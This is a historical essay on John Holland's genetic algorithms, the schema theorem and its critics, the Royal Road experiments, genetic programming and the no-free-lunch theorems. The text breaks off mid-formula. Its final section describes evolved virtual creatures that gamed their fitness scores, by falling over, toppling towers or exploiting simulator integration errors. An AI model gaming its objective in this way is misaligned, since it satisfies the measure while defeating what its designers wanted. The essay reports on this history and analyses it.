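# John Holland's genetic algorithms and evolutionary computation, 1975 to 1995

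## How does a genetic algorithm work, and what did Holland claim for it in 1975?

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that search for solutions by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, drops most of the weak ones and makes altered copies of the strong ones. It repeats this, often hundreds of times. The genetic algorithm is the best known of these methods. John Holland (1929–2015), who taught at the University of Michigan for more than fifty years, invented it in the 1960s and set out the theory behind it in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975, reissued in 1992). In Holland's version, the candidates are usually strings of bits, and the program makes new ones mainly by joining parts of two old ones.

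Holland wanted a theory that would cover all kinds of adaptation, rather than a method of optimisation. The journalist Kevin Kelly relates in *Out of Control* that in 1953 Holland was browsing in Michigan's mathematics library when he came across R. A. Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, and realised for the first time that one could do significant mathematics on evolution. He came to think of learning as one kind of adaptation. The 1975 book's chapter of illustrations has sections on genetics, economics, game-playing, pattern recognition and the central nervous system, while function optimisation (finding the inputs that give a formula its highest value) shares a section with control. *Adaptive Computation* (2016), an appreciation by his collaborators Stephanie Forrest and Melanie Mitchell, describes the algorithm's later engineering successes as, for Holland, "just icing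 on the cake". In his view adaptive systems never arrive at a final best state. Much of the later argument over his claims concerns this difference between adaptation and optimisation, because many critics tested the genetic algorithm as an optimiser.

### The parts and the cycle

A genetic algorithm works on coded descriptions. The code is called the genotype, and what is built from it is the phenotype. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must find its way out of a room in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (for example, `10` for forward and `01` for left), so the genotype is a string of 200 bits and the phenotype is the route the robot follows. A fitness function automatically scores each candidate, and the scores determine which candidates reproduce. Here the program runs the route and assigns a higher fitness the closer the robot ends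 up to the exit.

Altenberg (2016) points out in *Evolutionary Computation* that "fitness" in population genetics means the expected number of offspring, whereas in evolutionary computation it is shorthand for the value of whatever measure the designer wants to improve. In a genetic algorithm, a bit string leaves descendants because a formula gave it a high value, and that formula is the algorithm's only information about what its designer wants.

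Three operations turn one generation into the next. Selection picks parents, favouring those with high fitness. Crossover cuts two parents' genotypes at the same random point and swaps the pieces to make two offspring. Mutation occasionally flips a bit. Holland saw mutation as a kind of insurance. If every string in the population had a 1 in the first position, crossover could never bring back a 0, but mutation could.

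Mitchell (1996) works through one generation by hand in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*. Each string has eight bits, and its fitness is the number of ones it contains. Each pair of parents has a 0.7 chance of crossing over, and each bit has a 0.001 chance of mutating. The random starting population has four strings with an average fitness of 3. A string's expected number of copies is its fitness divided by that average.

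| String | Genotype | Fitness | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `00000110` | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | `11101110` | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | `00100000` | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | `00110100` | 3 | 1.00 |

The program picks parents by spinning a roulette wheel on which each string's slice is proportional to its fitness. Suppose four spins pair B with D and B with C. By chance, A is never picked, so it leaves no offspring.

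B and D cross over after the first bit. The first bit of B joined to the last seven of D gives `10110100`, and the first bit of D joined to the last seven of B gives `01101110`. B and C do not cross over, so their offspring are copies. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of `10110100` and the first bit of the copy of B. (At a rate of 0.001, a population this small would average only about one flip every thirty generations.) The new population is `10110000`, `01101110`, `00100000` and `01101110`, with fitnesses 3, 5, 1 and 5.

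Average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, which had six ones, is gone. Nothing in the basic procedure protects the best string, though the population as a whole usually improves. Real runs differ mainly in scale. Mitchell gives 50 to 1,000 as the typical range for both string length and population size, and 50 to 500 or more generations for a run.

### The schema theorem

Why should this shuffling get anywhere? Holland's answer was to look past individual strings to the patterns they share. A schema is a template such as `1**0`, in which an asterisk matches either bit, so that `1**0` stands for all four strings that begin with 1 and end with 0. Its order is the number of fixed positions (here two), and its defining length is the distance between the outermost fixed positions (here three). The schema theorem puts a floor under the number of strings matching a schema H that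 one can expect in the next generation:

expected copies ≥ m(H,t) · f(H)/f̄ · [1 − p_c·δ(H)/(l−1)] · (1−p_m)^o(H)

- m(H,t) is the number of strings in generation t that match H.
- f(H)/f̄ is the average fitness of those strings divided by the average fitness of the population. This factor is the work of selection. If strings with the pattern score 20 per cent above average, they get 20 per cent more offspring.
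- The square bracket allows for damage by crossover. A pair crosses over with probability p_c, at one of the l−1 places where a string of length l can be cut. Only a cut between the outermost fixed positions can break the pattern, and δ(H), the defining length, counts those places.
- The last factor allows for mutation. Each of the o(H) fixed bits escapes with probability 1−p_m, and the pattern survives only if all of them do.

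The hand-worked generation gives a quick check. Only B matches the schema `****111*`, and its fitness is twice the average, so selection alone should give two copies. Allowing for crossover and mutation lowers the guaranteed minimum for the expected number of copies to about 1.6. The new population has two.

The bracket can greatly reduce the number of copies the theorem guarantees, even for a fit schema. Suppose a schema with two fixed positions has 20 copies in a population of ten-bit strings, with a fitness ratio of 1.2, p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.001. Selection raises the 20 copies to 24. If the two fixed positions are neighbours, only one of the nine possible cuts can separate them, so the crossover factor is about 0.92 and the schema keeps at least about 22.1 copies. If they are at opposite ends of the string, every cut falls between them. The factor drops to 0.3, and the theorem guarantees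 only about 7.2 copies, although the schema is just as fit.

Actual losses will usually be smaller than that. A cut does no harm when the other parent carries the same bits, and crossover sometimes creates a schema that neither parent had. The theorem is an inequality because it leaves out both effects, but it still favours compact patterns. Holland's original scheme had a fourth operation, inversion, which reverses a stretch of the string and can in principle bring together bits that work well as a group.

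If the neighbouring pair kept its 20 per cent advantage, 20 copies would become about 54 after ten generations. The theorem is famous for this exponential growth. The growth can't last long, because as a good pattern spreads, it raises the average that the formula compares it with.

### Building blocks and slot machines

Holland built on the schema theorem to explain how the algorithm solves problems. In his account, short, fit schemata of low order multiply, and crossover brings them together on the same string. The combinations are fitter still and multiply in turn. This is the building-block hypothesis, and it is a separate claim from the theorem. The theorem's inequality accounts for the damage crossover does to schemata but leaves out its role in combining them, which is supposed to make the algorithm powerful.

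Holland also argued that the algorithm gathers evidence about far more patterns, or schemata, than it has strings. A ten-bit string matches 1,024 of the 59,049 possible schemata, so its score adds a little evidence about each of those 1,024. He called this implicit parallelism. The 1,024 estimates are far from independent, though, because they all share the same score.

The boldest claim in the book was that this sampling is close to the best possible. Holland argued for it by way of a gambler with N coins and a slot machine with two arms. The arms pay different averages, μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ the higher, and the gambler doesn't know which arm is which. Every coin spent finding out is a coin that may go into the wrong arm. Suppose the gambler puts n coins into the arm that looks worse and N−n into the one that looks better, and let q be the probability that appearances mislead. The expected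 loss is then

(μ₁ − μ₂) · [q·(N−n) + (1−q)·n]

The left-hand term inside the bracket is the loss from backing the wrong arm, and the right-hand term is the loss from testing. More testing makes q smaller but increases the loss from testing. Holland calculated that the best compromise gives the better-looking arm a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number given to the other. (His original derivation needed repair. Dan Frantz supplied a better approximation, and Holland returned to the problem in the last chapter of the 1992 edition.) In a genetic algorithm, the arms correspond to schemata and the payoffs to their average fitness. The schema theorem gives above-average schemata exponentially growing numbers of trials. Holland therefore concluded that a population under selection and crossover divides its trials among schemata in nearly the optimal way, without keeping any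 records.

### What the theory leaves open

The schema theorem is correct, but it covers only one generation. Predicting the next one requires a new value of f(H), because f(H) is an average over the strings in the population, and selection has just changed those. John Grefenstette, one of the theory's most persistent critics, argued that without unrealistic assumptions it is hard, if not impossible, to combine these single-generation predictions into a long-range forecast. The theorem also doesn't show that the algorithm will ever find the best solution. Popular writers overlooked this. Kelly, for instance, wrote that implicit parallelism is how evolutionary processes "guarantee you climb not just any peak but the tallest peak", but nothing in Holland's mathematics supports that claim.

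The theorem's generality is also a weakness. As Mitchell notes, the inequality applies to any subset of strings, not only to schemata, and it holds for every fitness function, including those on which genetic algorithms do badly. It therefore can't explain why they do well on the others. Heinz Mühlenbein thought the theorem almost a tautology, a restatement of what selection in proportion to fitness means. Altenberg's *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995) lists him with Grefenstette, James Baker and Nicholas Radcliffe as dissenters from the usual view that the theorem explains the algorithm's power. Radcliffe also used this generality in *Equivalence Class Analysis of Genetic Algorithms* (1991) to extend Holland's analysis from strings to candidates of any form.

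The bandit argument also has a gap, because a slot machine's arms are independent and schemata overlap. Grefenstette and Baker showed this in 1989 with a small fitness function. A string scores 2 if it begins `111`, 1 if it begins with 0, and 0 otherwise. Over all possible strings, those that begin with 0 average 1 and those that begin with 1 average only ½, so a gambler who tested the two arms fairly would settle on 0. A genetic algorithm's population soon fills with strings that begin `111`, and the observed payoff of "begins with 1" climbs towards 2. Further trials can't be used to estimate its true average, because they all test strings that begin `111`.

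The algorithm has found the best strings in this example, but it isn't doing what the bandit argument describes. Holland replied by narrowing the claim, as Mitchell reports from conversation and correspondence. He said that schemata compete only with direct rivals that fix the same positions, and that the near-optimal split holds only where fitness within each rival is fairly uniform across the current population. This narrower claim doesn't cover the example, and Mitchell wrote that it is not clear how often it covers real problems.

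The bandit argument is about the gambler's total winnings. Someone who uses a genetic algorithm to design a circuit wants one good circuit at the end and doesn't care how bad the thousands of rejected ones were. The optimal split of trials for that purpose may be quite different. Kenneth De Jong, who had written a doctoral thesis on genetic algorithms at Michigan in 1975, used this distinction to defend Holland's algorithm. He argued in 1993 that it maximises cumulative payoff, and that it does so "by not investing too much effort in finding cleverly hidden peaks". On this view, missing the highest peak is not a defect, because finding it is a job for a different algorithm.

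I think De Jong's point holds for Holland's own purposes.

It suits a controller that must run a machine while it learns, or a forecaster who gains or loses on every prediction. It is less useful to the many engineers who used the algorithm as an optimiser. Mitchell advised them to use the genetic algorithm to find a promising region, then switch to a simpler hill-climbing method to find the best solution there.

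### The Royal Road

In the early 1990s Holland and two colleagues tested the building-block hypothesis on a problem designed to suit it. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) wrote in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that users of genetic algorithms generally took the hypothesis as "an article of faith". Their test problem used strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. To reward the intermediate steps that the hypothesis calls for, they gave a string points for each block made up entirely of ones, with bonuses for completed pairs of neighbouring blocks, completed halves and the whole string.

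Crossover helped the algorithm find the string of all ones faster. Over 50 runs with a population of 128, it needed 590 generations on average, compared with 1,022 without crossover. An ordinary hill climber, which changes one bit at a time and keeps improvements, never found the string. The team then removed the intermediate bonuses, expecting the search to slow down, but it took only 427 generations.

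The results in the follow-up paper, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, were worse for the hypothesis. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest used the simplest version of the problem, called R1, which gives eight points for each finished block and no bonuses. They ran the genetic algorithm and three kinds of hill climber 200 times each and counted how many strings each method had to score before it found the optimum.

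| Method | Mean evaluations | Median evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 | 54,208 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 | 5,775 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | not found in 256,000 | not found in 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | not found in 256,000 | not found in 256,000 |

Random-mutation hill climbing is a very simple search method that flips one random bit at a time and keeps the result unless the score falls. It was ten times faster than the genetic algorithm on a "royal road" problem, which was designed to suit the latter.

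A block with seven ones scores no more than a block with none, so most single flips don't change the fitness. The other two hill climbers move only when the score rises, so on such flat ground they give up and start again elsewhere. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the random-mutation climber rejects a flip only if the score falls, so it can wander across the plateau until it happens to complete a block. It then never loses that block, because any flip inside it lowers the score. One block takes about 301 evaluations on average. Later blocks take longer because more flips land in finished blocks and are rejected. The predicted total for all eight is 6,549 evaluations, close to the observed figure.

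The genetic algorithm suffered from a problem called hitchhiking. In one typical run, two strings in the starting population had the second block complete and two had the fourth. Their descendants spread fast, carrying along whatever zeros lay in the third block between them. A string with a complete third block appeared early on, but fitter strings with those zeros soon displaced it. The population had stopped sampling the third block independently of its neighbours, and implicit parallelism requires independent sampling. The intermediate bonuses in the 1992 experiment had made this worse by giving the strings that did well early an even bigger lead.

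In the same paper, Holland and his two co-authors responded to these results by asking how fast a genetic algorithm would be if it worked exactly as the theory describes. Their idealised version draws a new random string each time, keeps the first one that contains a complete block, and splices in each new block as it finds it. On R1 it needs about 696 evaluations, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's total. With N blocks of K bits, the idealised algorithm takes time on the order of 2^K·ln N and the hill climber 2^K·N·ln N, so the advantage grows with the number of blocks. But the idealised algorithm must recognise the right blocks in advance, and anyone who could do that would have no need to search. The calculation gives a limit on how well a real genetic algorithm could do on R1, and the actual one was nearly 90 times slower than the idealised version.

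A later function, R4, was designed to reduce hitchhiking. It used 128-bit strings and raised fitness only slightly at each new level, so that early winners would not take over. On R4, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the random-mutation climber, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth and final level within a million evaluations. These 37 preliminary runs show that a genetic algorithm can beat this hill climber on some landscapes, but they provide little evidence about how common such landscapes are.

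In the theory's defence, R1 was an odd choice of showcase. Its blocks don't interact, so a method can finish them one at a time, and hill climbers are very good at problems of that kind. But *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms* found that simple random hill climbers also matched or beat the genetic algorithms designed for two problems from the published literature, one of them the scheduling of jobs in a workshop. *The building block fallacy* went further and argued that Holland's own schema analysis should lead one to expect such defeats. The arithmetic of the ten-bit example suggests one possible reason, which is that crossover becomes more likely to break blocks as they combine into longer ones.

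In 2016, Forrest and Mitchell wrote in *Adaptive Computation* that the most controversial part of Holland's legacy is how far anyone can show, by experiment or proof, that adaptive systems obey the principles he proposed.

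## How did genetic algorithms grow into a field, and what did genetic programming add?

Two other groups began to evolve solutions in the 1960s, independently of Holland and of each other. In one group, students at the Technical University of Berlin were using a wind tunnel in 1963 to find the best shapes for bodies in a flow. According to *What's an Evolution Strategy (ES)?*, they first tried standard methods, such as adjusting one variable at a time, without success. Ingo Rechenberg then proposed making random changes to the numbers that defined the shape, as mutation does in nature. He developed this "evolution strategy" with Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert, at first using a population of one.

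*A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* lists the questions that Schwefel's adviser set for his 1965 diploma thesis. Did the method beat classical ones when there were many variables? How did it cope with noise? And what was the best mix of large, medium and small mutations? The last question shaped much of the later work. A candidate in an evolution strategy is a list of real numbers, and mutation adds a random amount to each. If the steps are too big they overshoot, and if they are too small the search crawls. Schwefel's solution was to put the step size σ into the genotype and let it evolve too. In the simplest version, mutation changes σ first and then uses the new value to change each number xᵢ:

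σ′ = σ · exp(τ · N)

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + σ′ · Nᵢ

N and each Nᵢ are fresh random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and τ sets how fast the step size σ can change. A good step size spreads because it tends to produce good offspring, even though the algorithm never scores σ directly.

In the United States, Lawrence Fogel wanted to create artificial intelligence and used prediction as the test of it. His evolutionary programming bred finite state machines, abstract devices that read a symbol, move between a limited number of internal states and output another symbol. Fogel compared each output with the next symbol in the input and rewarded correct predictions. The method had no crossover, but mutation could change an output symbol, redirect a transition, add or delete a state, or change the starting state.

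The table draws on *An Overview of Evolutionary Computation* (Spears, De Jong and colleagues) and *Evolutionary Computation: Comments on the History and Current State* (Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel, 1997).

| Method | Original candidates | Mutation | Crossover | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Bit strings | Rare, a background operator | Main source of new candidates | Offspring replace parents |
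| Evolution strategy | Lists of real numbers | Main operator, with evolving step sizes | Swaps or averages parents' numbers (a later addition) | The best offspring, or the best of parents and offspring |
| Evolutionary programming | Finite state machines | Only operator | None | Winners of a partly random contest among parents and offspring |

The disagreement about crossover bears on Holland's building-block hypothesis. If evolutionary programming could make progress without crossover, recombining good parts was not essential to evolutionary search. Crossover did help evolution strategies, but perhaps for a different reason. Bäck and colleagues report an analysis by Hans-Georg Beyer, who concluded that on a simple bowl-shaped function crossover works by "genetic repair", cancelling the harmful parts of mutations. They add that nobody had a generally useful method for choosing a crossover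 operator. On the same kind of function, an evolution strategy with the wrong operator could move away from the optimum.

### From a thesis to a field

De Jong's 1975 thesis gave genetic algorithms an experimental basis. He systematically varied the algorithm's settings and measured both its performance during a run and the best result it found. His test functions became standard, and researchers were still using them two decades later. But few people outside the field knew of this work, and Bäck and colleagues attribute that mainly to the lack of powerful computers.

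The first International Conference on Genetic Algorithms met in Pittsburgh in July 1985. dblp's *1st ICGA 1985* lists 23 papers. Holland's "Properties of the Bucket Brigade" came first, and was about his classifier systems rather than optimisation. Several other talks also discussed classifier systems.

A classifier system is a population of if-then rules that learns while it acts. Rules whose conditions match the current situation compete to post messages on a shared list, and these messages can trigger further rules or actions. A genetic algorithm improves the population by breeding new rules from strong ones, while an algorithm called the bucket brigade adjusts the strength of existing rules. The bucket brigade is needed because rewards often come well after the actions that led to them, as when a move in a board game sets up a later win.

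The bucket brigade deals with this by making each rule give part of its strength to the rule that set it up. Suppose three rules always fire in sequence. Each starts with a strength of 10 and gives a tenth of it to its predecessor, and the last one receives a reward of 100. On the first run, only the last rule gains. On the second, it has a strength of 109 and gives 10.9 to the middle rule, which becomes stronger. The first rule begins to gain on the third run. Credit travels back one step per run without any record of the whole sequence, though a long chain needs many repetitions. Forrest and Mitchell, in *Adaptive Computation*, see this scheme as a forerunner of temporal-difference methods, a family of techniques in modern reinforcement learning (learning from reward). They add that other methods have since become more popular for practical control problems.

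Much of the rest of the 1985 programme was engineering. Lawrence Davis scheduled jobs in a workshop, Derek Smith packed bins, and Michael Fourman compacted symbolic layouts. Two papers tackled the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ordinary crossover fails on this problem. For example, joining the first two cities of the tour ABCDE to the last three of CEBAD gives ABBAD, which visits A and B twice and misses C and E. Researchers therefore designed crossover operators that always produce a legal tour. By 1985, Holland's followers were already fitting his method to particular problems, although his bit strings were supposed to suit any problem.

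More conferences were held in 1987, 1989 and 1991, and a workshop on the theory of genetic algorithms began in 1990. David Goldberg, a civil engineer who had studied under Holland and worked on software for simulating fluid flow, published the textbook *Genetic Algorithms in Search, Optimization, and Machine Learning* in 1989. It became one of the field's most cited works. Optimisation became by far the largest use of genetic algorithms.

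The three schools hardly knew each other's work until they met at conferences in the early 1990s, including Parallel Problem Solving from Nature, which began in Germany in 1990. The overview by Spears and colleagues had authors from all three schools. The journal *Evolutionary Computation* followed in 1993, with De Jong as its founding editor. The schools' methods also mixed, and by 1997 Bäck and colleagues thought the old labels could sometimes be misleading.

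### Breeding programs

A fixed-length bit string is an awkward way to represent a computer program, because nobody knows in advance how long the program should be or what structure it needs. Nichael Cramer addressed this problem at the 1985 conference. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that Cramer's first language, JB, stored a program as a list of statements and had trouble with crossover. His second, TB, stored it as a tree, and crossover exchanged whole branches. Cramer used the approach to evolve short programs that multiplied two numbers.

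John Koza of Stanford University turned the idea into a general method, described at length in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. His paper *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents* gives a shorter account. The user supplies a function set, such as arithmetic operations or if-then tests, and a terminal set, which contains the inputs, constants and basic actions. A program is a tree with functions at its branching points and terminals at its tips. Every function must accept whatever any other function can return, so any tree built from these parts will run. Crossover picks a random point in each of two parents and swaps the branches below. The computer measures fitness by running each program and scoring what it does.

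Koza illustrates crossover with two small logical expressions in the programming language Lisp, which puts the operator before its arguments. D0 and D1 are inputs that can be 0 or 1. The crossover swaps `(NOT D1)` in the first parent with `(AND (NOT D0) (NOT D1))` in the second. If the goal is a program that returns 1 exactly when the two inputs are equal, the fitness can be the number of correct answers over the four possible combinations of inputs.

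| Program | Expression | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | `(OR (NOT D1) (AND D0 D1))` | 3 |
| Parent 2 | `(OR (OR D1 (NOT D0)) (AND (NOT D0) (NOT D1)))` | 3 |
| Offspring 1 | `(OR (AND (NOT D0) (NOT D1)) (AND D0 D1))` | 4 |
| Offspring 2 | `(OR (OR D1 (NOT D0)) (NOT D1))` | 2 |

The first offspring is perfect. Koza calls it a solution for "exclusive-or", but that function returns 1 when the inputs differ, and this offspring does the opposite. The second always returns 1 and is worse than either parent. The parents have six and ten points where a branch can be cut, giving 60 possible pairs of cuts, and Koza chose a pair that happens to produce a perfect offspring.

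His artificial ant is a harder test. The ant moves on a 32-by-32 grid whose edges wrap around, and must collect 89 stones along a winding trail with gaps of up to three cells. It can see only the cell in front of it. David Jefferson, Robert Collins and colleagues had already solved a version of this task with a conventional genetic algorithm. They encoded each ant's finite state machine in 453 bits and bred a population of 65,536 for 200 generations, which took about ten hours on a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer. Their best ant collected every stone in exactly the 200 steps allowed.

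Koza used two functions, one that tested for a stone ahead and one that carried out instructions in order. The terminals were "advance", "turn right" and "turn left". Fitness was the number of stones collected in 400 steps. In each generation, crossover produced 90 per cent of the new population and copying programs unchanged produced the other 10 per cent, with no mutation.

In one run, a perfect program appeared in the seventh generation. It moves the ant forward if there is a stone ahead. Otherwise the ant looks right and then left, steps onto any stone it finds there, and then moves forward regardless, which carries it across the gaps. Of 111 runs, each with 1,000 programs over 51 generations, 43 per cent succeeded. Eight such runs, or 408,000 programs, give about a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. A population of 2,000 raised the success rate to 67 per cent, but the total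 number of programs needed for that 99 per cent chance stayed the same.

The two experiments show that crossover on trees can find a short, readable program whose size and shape nobody specified. They don't show that trees are better than bit strings, because Koza gave his ants twice as many steps and gave every program a useful built-in function for branching on what the ant saw. Koza listed many other uses, from balancing a broom on a moving cart to rediscovering Kepler's third law from data. In *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* (1994), he went on to let programs evolve their own subroutines.

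### No free lunch

Koza had introduced his method by repeating Holland's claim that the genetic algorithm is "a mathematically near optimal approach to adaptation". In 1995 two researchers at the Santa Fe Institute set a strict limit on claims of this sort. Wolpert and Macready (1995), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when one averages over every possible problem. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

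Σ_f P(c | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(c | f, m, a₂)

The sum runs over all functions f that assign one of a finite set of scores to each of a finite set of candidates. An algorithm tests m different candidates, and c is the tally of their scores. Since the two sides are equal for every c, any measure of success that depends only on those scores, such as the best score found, is also equal on both sides.

Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, explains why by imagining an opponent who hasn't settled on a function and makes up a random score each time the algorithm tests a new candidate. This amounts to choosing a function at random from all possible functions. The next score doesn't depend on which candidate the algorithm picks, so no way of picking can help.

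Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Three candidates each score 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. The goal is to find the lowest score. Search A tests the candidates in the order 1, 2, 3, search B in the order 2, 3, 1, and search C in the order 3, 1, 2.

| Scores of candidates 1, 2, 3 | Tests needed by A | By B | By C |
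|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Even counting wins wouldn't identify a best method, because B beats A on three functions and loses on two, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C.

The theorem caused much argument in a field whose early conference papers had often claimed, for example, that two-point crossover was better than one-point. Culberson argued that such claims are false unless they include a condition such as "on the functions tested". Wolpert and Macready pointed out that appealing to nature didn't help either, because nobody had watched evolution compete with another strategy. For all anyone knew, breeding from the least fit might have found better organisms over the long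 run.

They also noted that the theorem counts only distinct candidates, so it doesn't cover the average fitness of the current generation, which an algorithm can raise simply by keeping good candidates and testing them again. Accumulated payoff, the measure in Holland's bandit argument, also counts repeated tests, so the theorem challenges the genetic algorithm most when the algorithm is used as an optimiser.

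Some practitioners accepted that an algorithm must suit its problem. Radcliffe and Surry urged researchers to build knowledge of a class of problems into the representation and the operators, as the designers of the travelling-salesman crossovers had done. They also saw some room for improvement without such knowledge, because most real algorithms waste time testing the same candidate twice.

Others replied that nobody wants to solve all possible problems. Most of the functions in the theorem's average are random noise, in which a candidate's score gives no hint about its neighbours' scores. Igel and Toussaint later made this objection precise in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They explain that, when all problems in a set are equally likely, algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that any reshuffling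 of scores among the candidates gives another problem in the set. They add that very few sets of problems have this property. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, finds that count unconvincing, because real problems aren't a random selection from all possible sets. He gives more weight to proofs that particular kinds of problem, including the travelling salesman, lack the property. He suggests that general-purpose algorithms may already be specialised for the kind of structure found in real problems.

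That reply explains how a genetic algorithm could beat random search on the problems people care about, but it doesn't show that the algorithm beats a hill climber on any of them. Only experiments or knowledge of the particular problem can show that.

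## How did evolved creatures and programs exploit loopholes?

An evolutionary search increases whatever its fitness function measures, which may not be what the programmer wanted. The best-known examples come from Karl Sims, who worked at Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, showed animals made of blocks that swam, walked, jumped and competed for a green cube. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for stick figures they designed themselves, but Sims evolved the body and its control circuit together.

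### Bodies grown from graphs

The genotype of a Sims creature is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. Each node describes a rigid block, including its dimensions and the type of joint that attaches it to its parent block. Each connection gives the position, angle and scale of the next block, and can mirror it. The program grows a body by starting at one node and following the connections, adding a block at each step. A node can connect to itself, with a limit on the number of repeats. If a body-segment node repeats four times and has two mirror-image connections to a leg node, the creature has four segments and eight legs, and a single mutation in the leg node alters all eight legs.

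Each node contains a smaller graph that describes a control circuit. Sensors for joint angles, contact and light feed into "neurons", each of which computes one of 23 functions, such as a sum, a comparison or a regular wave. The outputs become forces at the joints. Each copy of a leg has its own copy of the leg's circuit.

A typical population had 300 creatures. The program tested each one for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth and filled the other 240 places with their offspring. Fitter parents had more offspring. About 40 per cent of the offspring had a single parent. Half the rest came from crossover and half from grafting part of one parent's graph onto another's. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors.

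| Task | Basis of the score | Refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Speed of the centre of mass | Straight swimming beats circling, and speed late in the test counts for more |
| Walking | Speed over the ground | Vertical motion doesn't count, and the body settles before the test |
| Jumping | Greatest height of the lowest part | Average height of the lowest part, as an alternative |
| Following | Average speed towards a light | Several trials, with the light in different places |

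These scores produced many kinds of movement. Many swimmers simply paddled or wagged a tail, but some used pairs of flippers, and several long creatures swam like snakes. On land, some crawled like inchworms, some hopped, and some rocked themselves along by waving an appendage. The jumpers were less varied. Some light-followers evolved steering fins, while others failed to turn when the light was in certain positions. Sims also moved a water snake onto land, where its descendants evolved to crawl.

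Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations, inspected the best creatures from each and published a selection. The pictures therefore show what the method could produce, but not how often a run produced anything interesting.

### Exploiting the measure

Sims first tried to evolve walking by scoring creatures on their average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like motion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts that Sims co-authored, reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also turned somersaults, which carried them further.

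Falling raised a creature's score because it moved the centre of mass sideways. If a rigid, uniform pole 10 metres tall tips over without its foot slipping, its centre of mass starts 5 metres above the foot and ends 5 metres to one side of it. Over a ten-second test, that is an average of 0.5 metres a second with no walking. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, so selection could reward every small increase in height, whereas a working leg needs a suitable joint and a circuit that drives it at the right moments.

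Sims fixed this by letting each body collapse before the test began. The program first simulated the body without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass settled at a stable minimum height. Without friction, nothing pushes the pole sideways, so its foot slides one way as its top falls the other, and its centre of mass drops straight down. The pole is already flat on the ground when scoring starts, so it scores nothing.

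Sims's 1994 paper includes this remedy and notes that creatures may need to be prevented from reaching high speeds by falling over. The tall bodies and the somersaults come from the 2018 collection, published 24 years later. Memory isn't the only evidence for them, because Sims also has a video of "bloopers" on his website that shows creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

Peter Krcah, who later bred jumping creatures in a different simulator, found that closing one loophole can open another. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of mass reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. Some of the new creatures were still extremely tall, and their scores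 were almost ten times better. Each was a long pole with a heavy head that kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high. Sims's jumping score would probably have prevented both tricks if it used the lowest part at each moment, because a tower always has a part on the ground and a toppling pole's head soon lands there.

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using a commercial physics engine. Their paper *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes two more ways that creatures scored without travelling properly. Some swimmers gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. Others started the test folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass. Creatures using either trick outscored most of the random creatures in the early generations, so both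 tricks spread. The population often got stuck there because no small mutation led to anything better.

Taylor and Massey tried Sims's refinement of giving more weight to speed late in the test, which helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often. They also tried measuring the distance covered by the body part that moved least. Longer tests gave more confidence that a creature would keep going, but no guarantee, and they slowed the search. They thought a sufficiently careful score could presumably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but they had wanted to give the computer only a general description of the task, and each repair made the description more detailed. Simple scores still produced good swimmers in some runs.

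### Exploiting the simulator

The falling tower exploited a flaw in the score, since a real tower would also cover ground by falling over. To close this kind of loophole, a programmer must change the score or the conditions of the test. Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics, using tricks that would fail in the real world, and a programmer must correct the physics to stop them.

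Lehman and colleagues describe how some of Sims's simulated swimmers exploited errors in his physics simulator. The simulator originally calculated motion by Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but build up for fast ones. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

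A weight bouncing on a spring shows how such errors can create energy. With Euler's method, every step multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + (ωh)²

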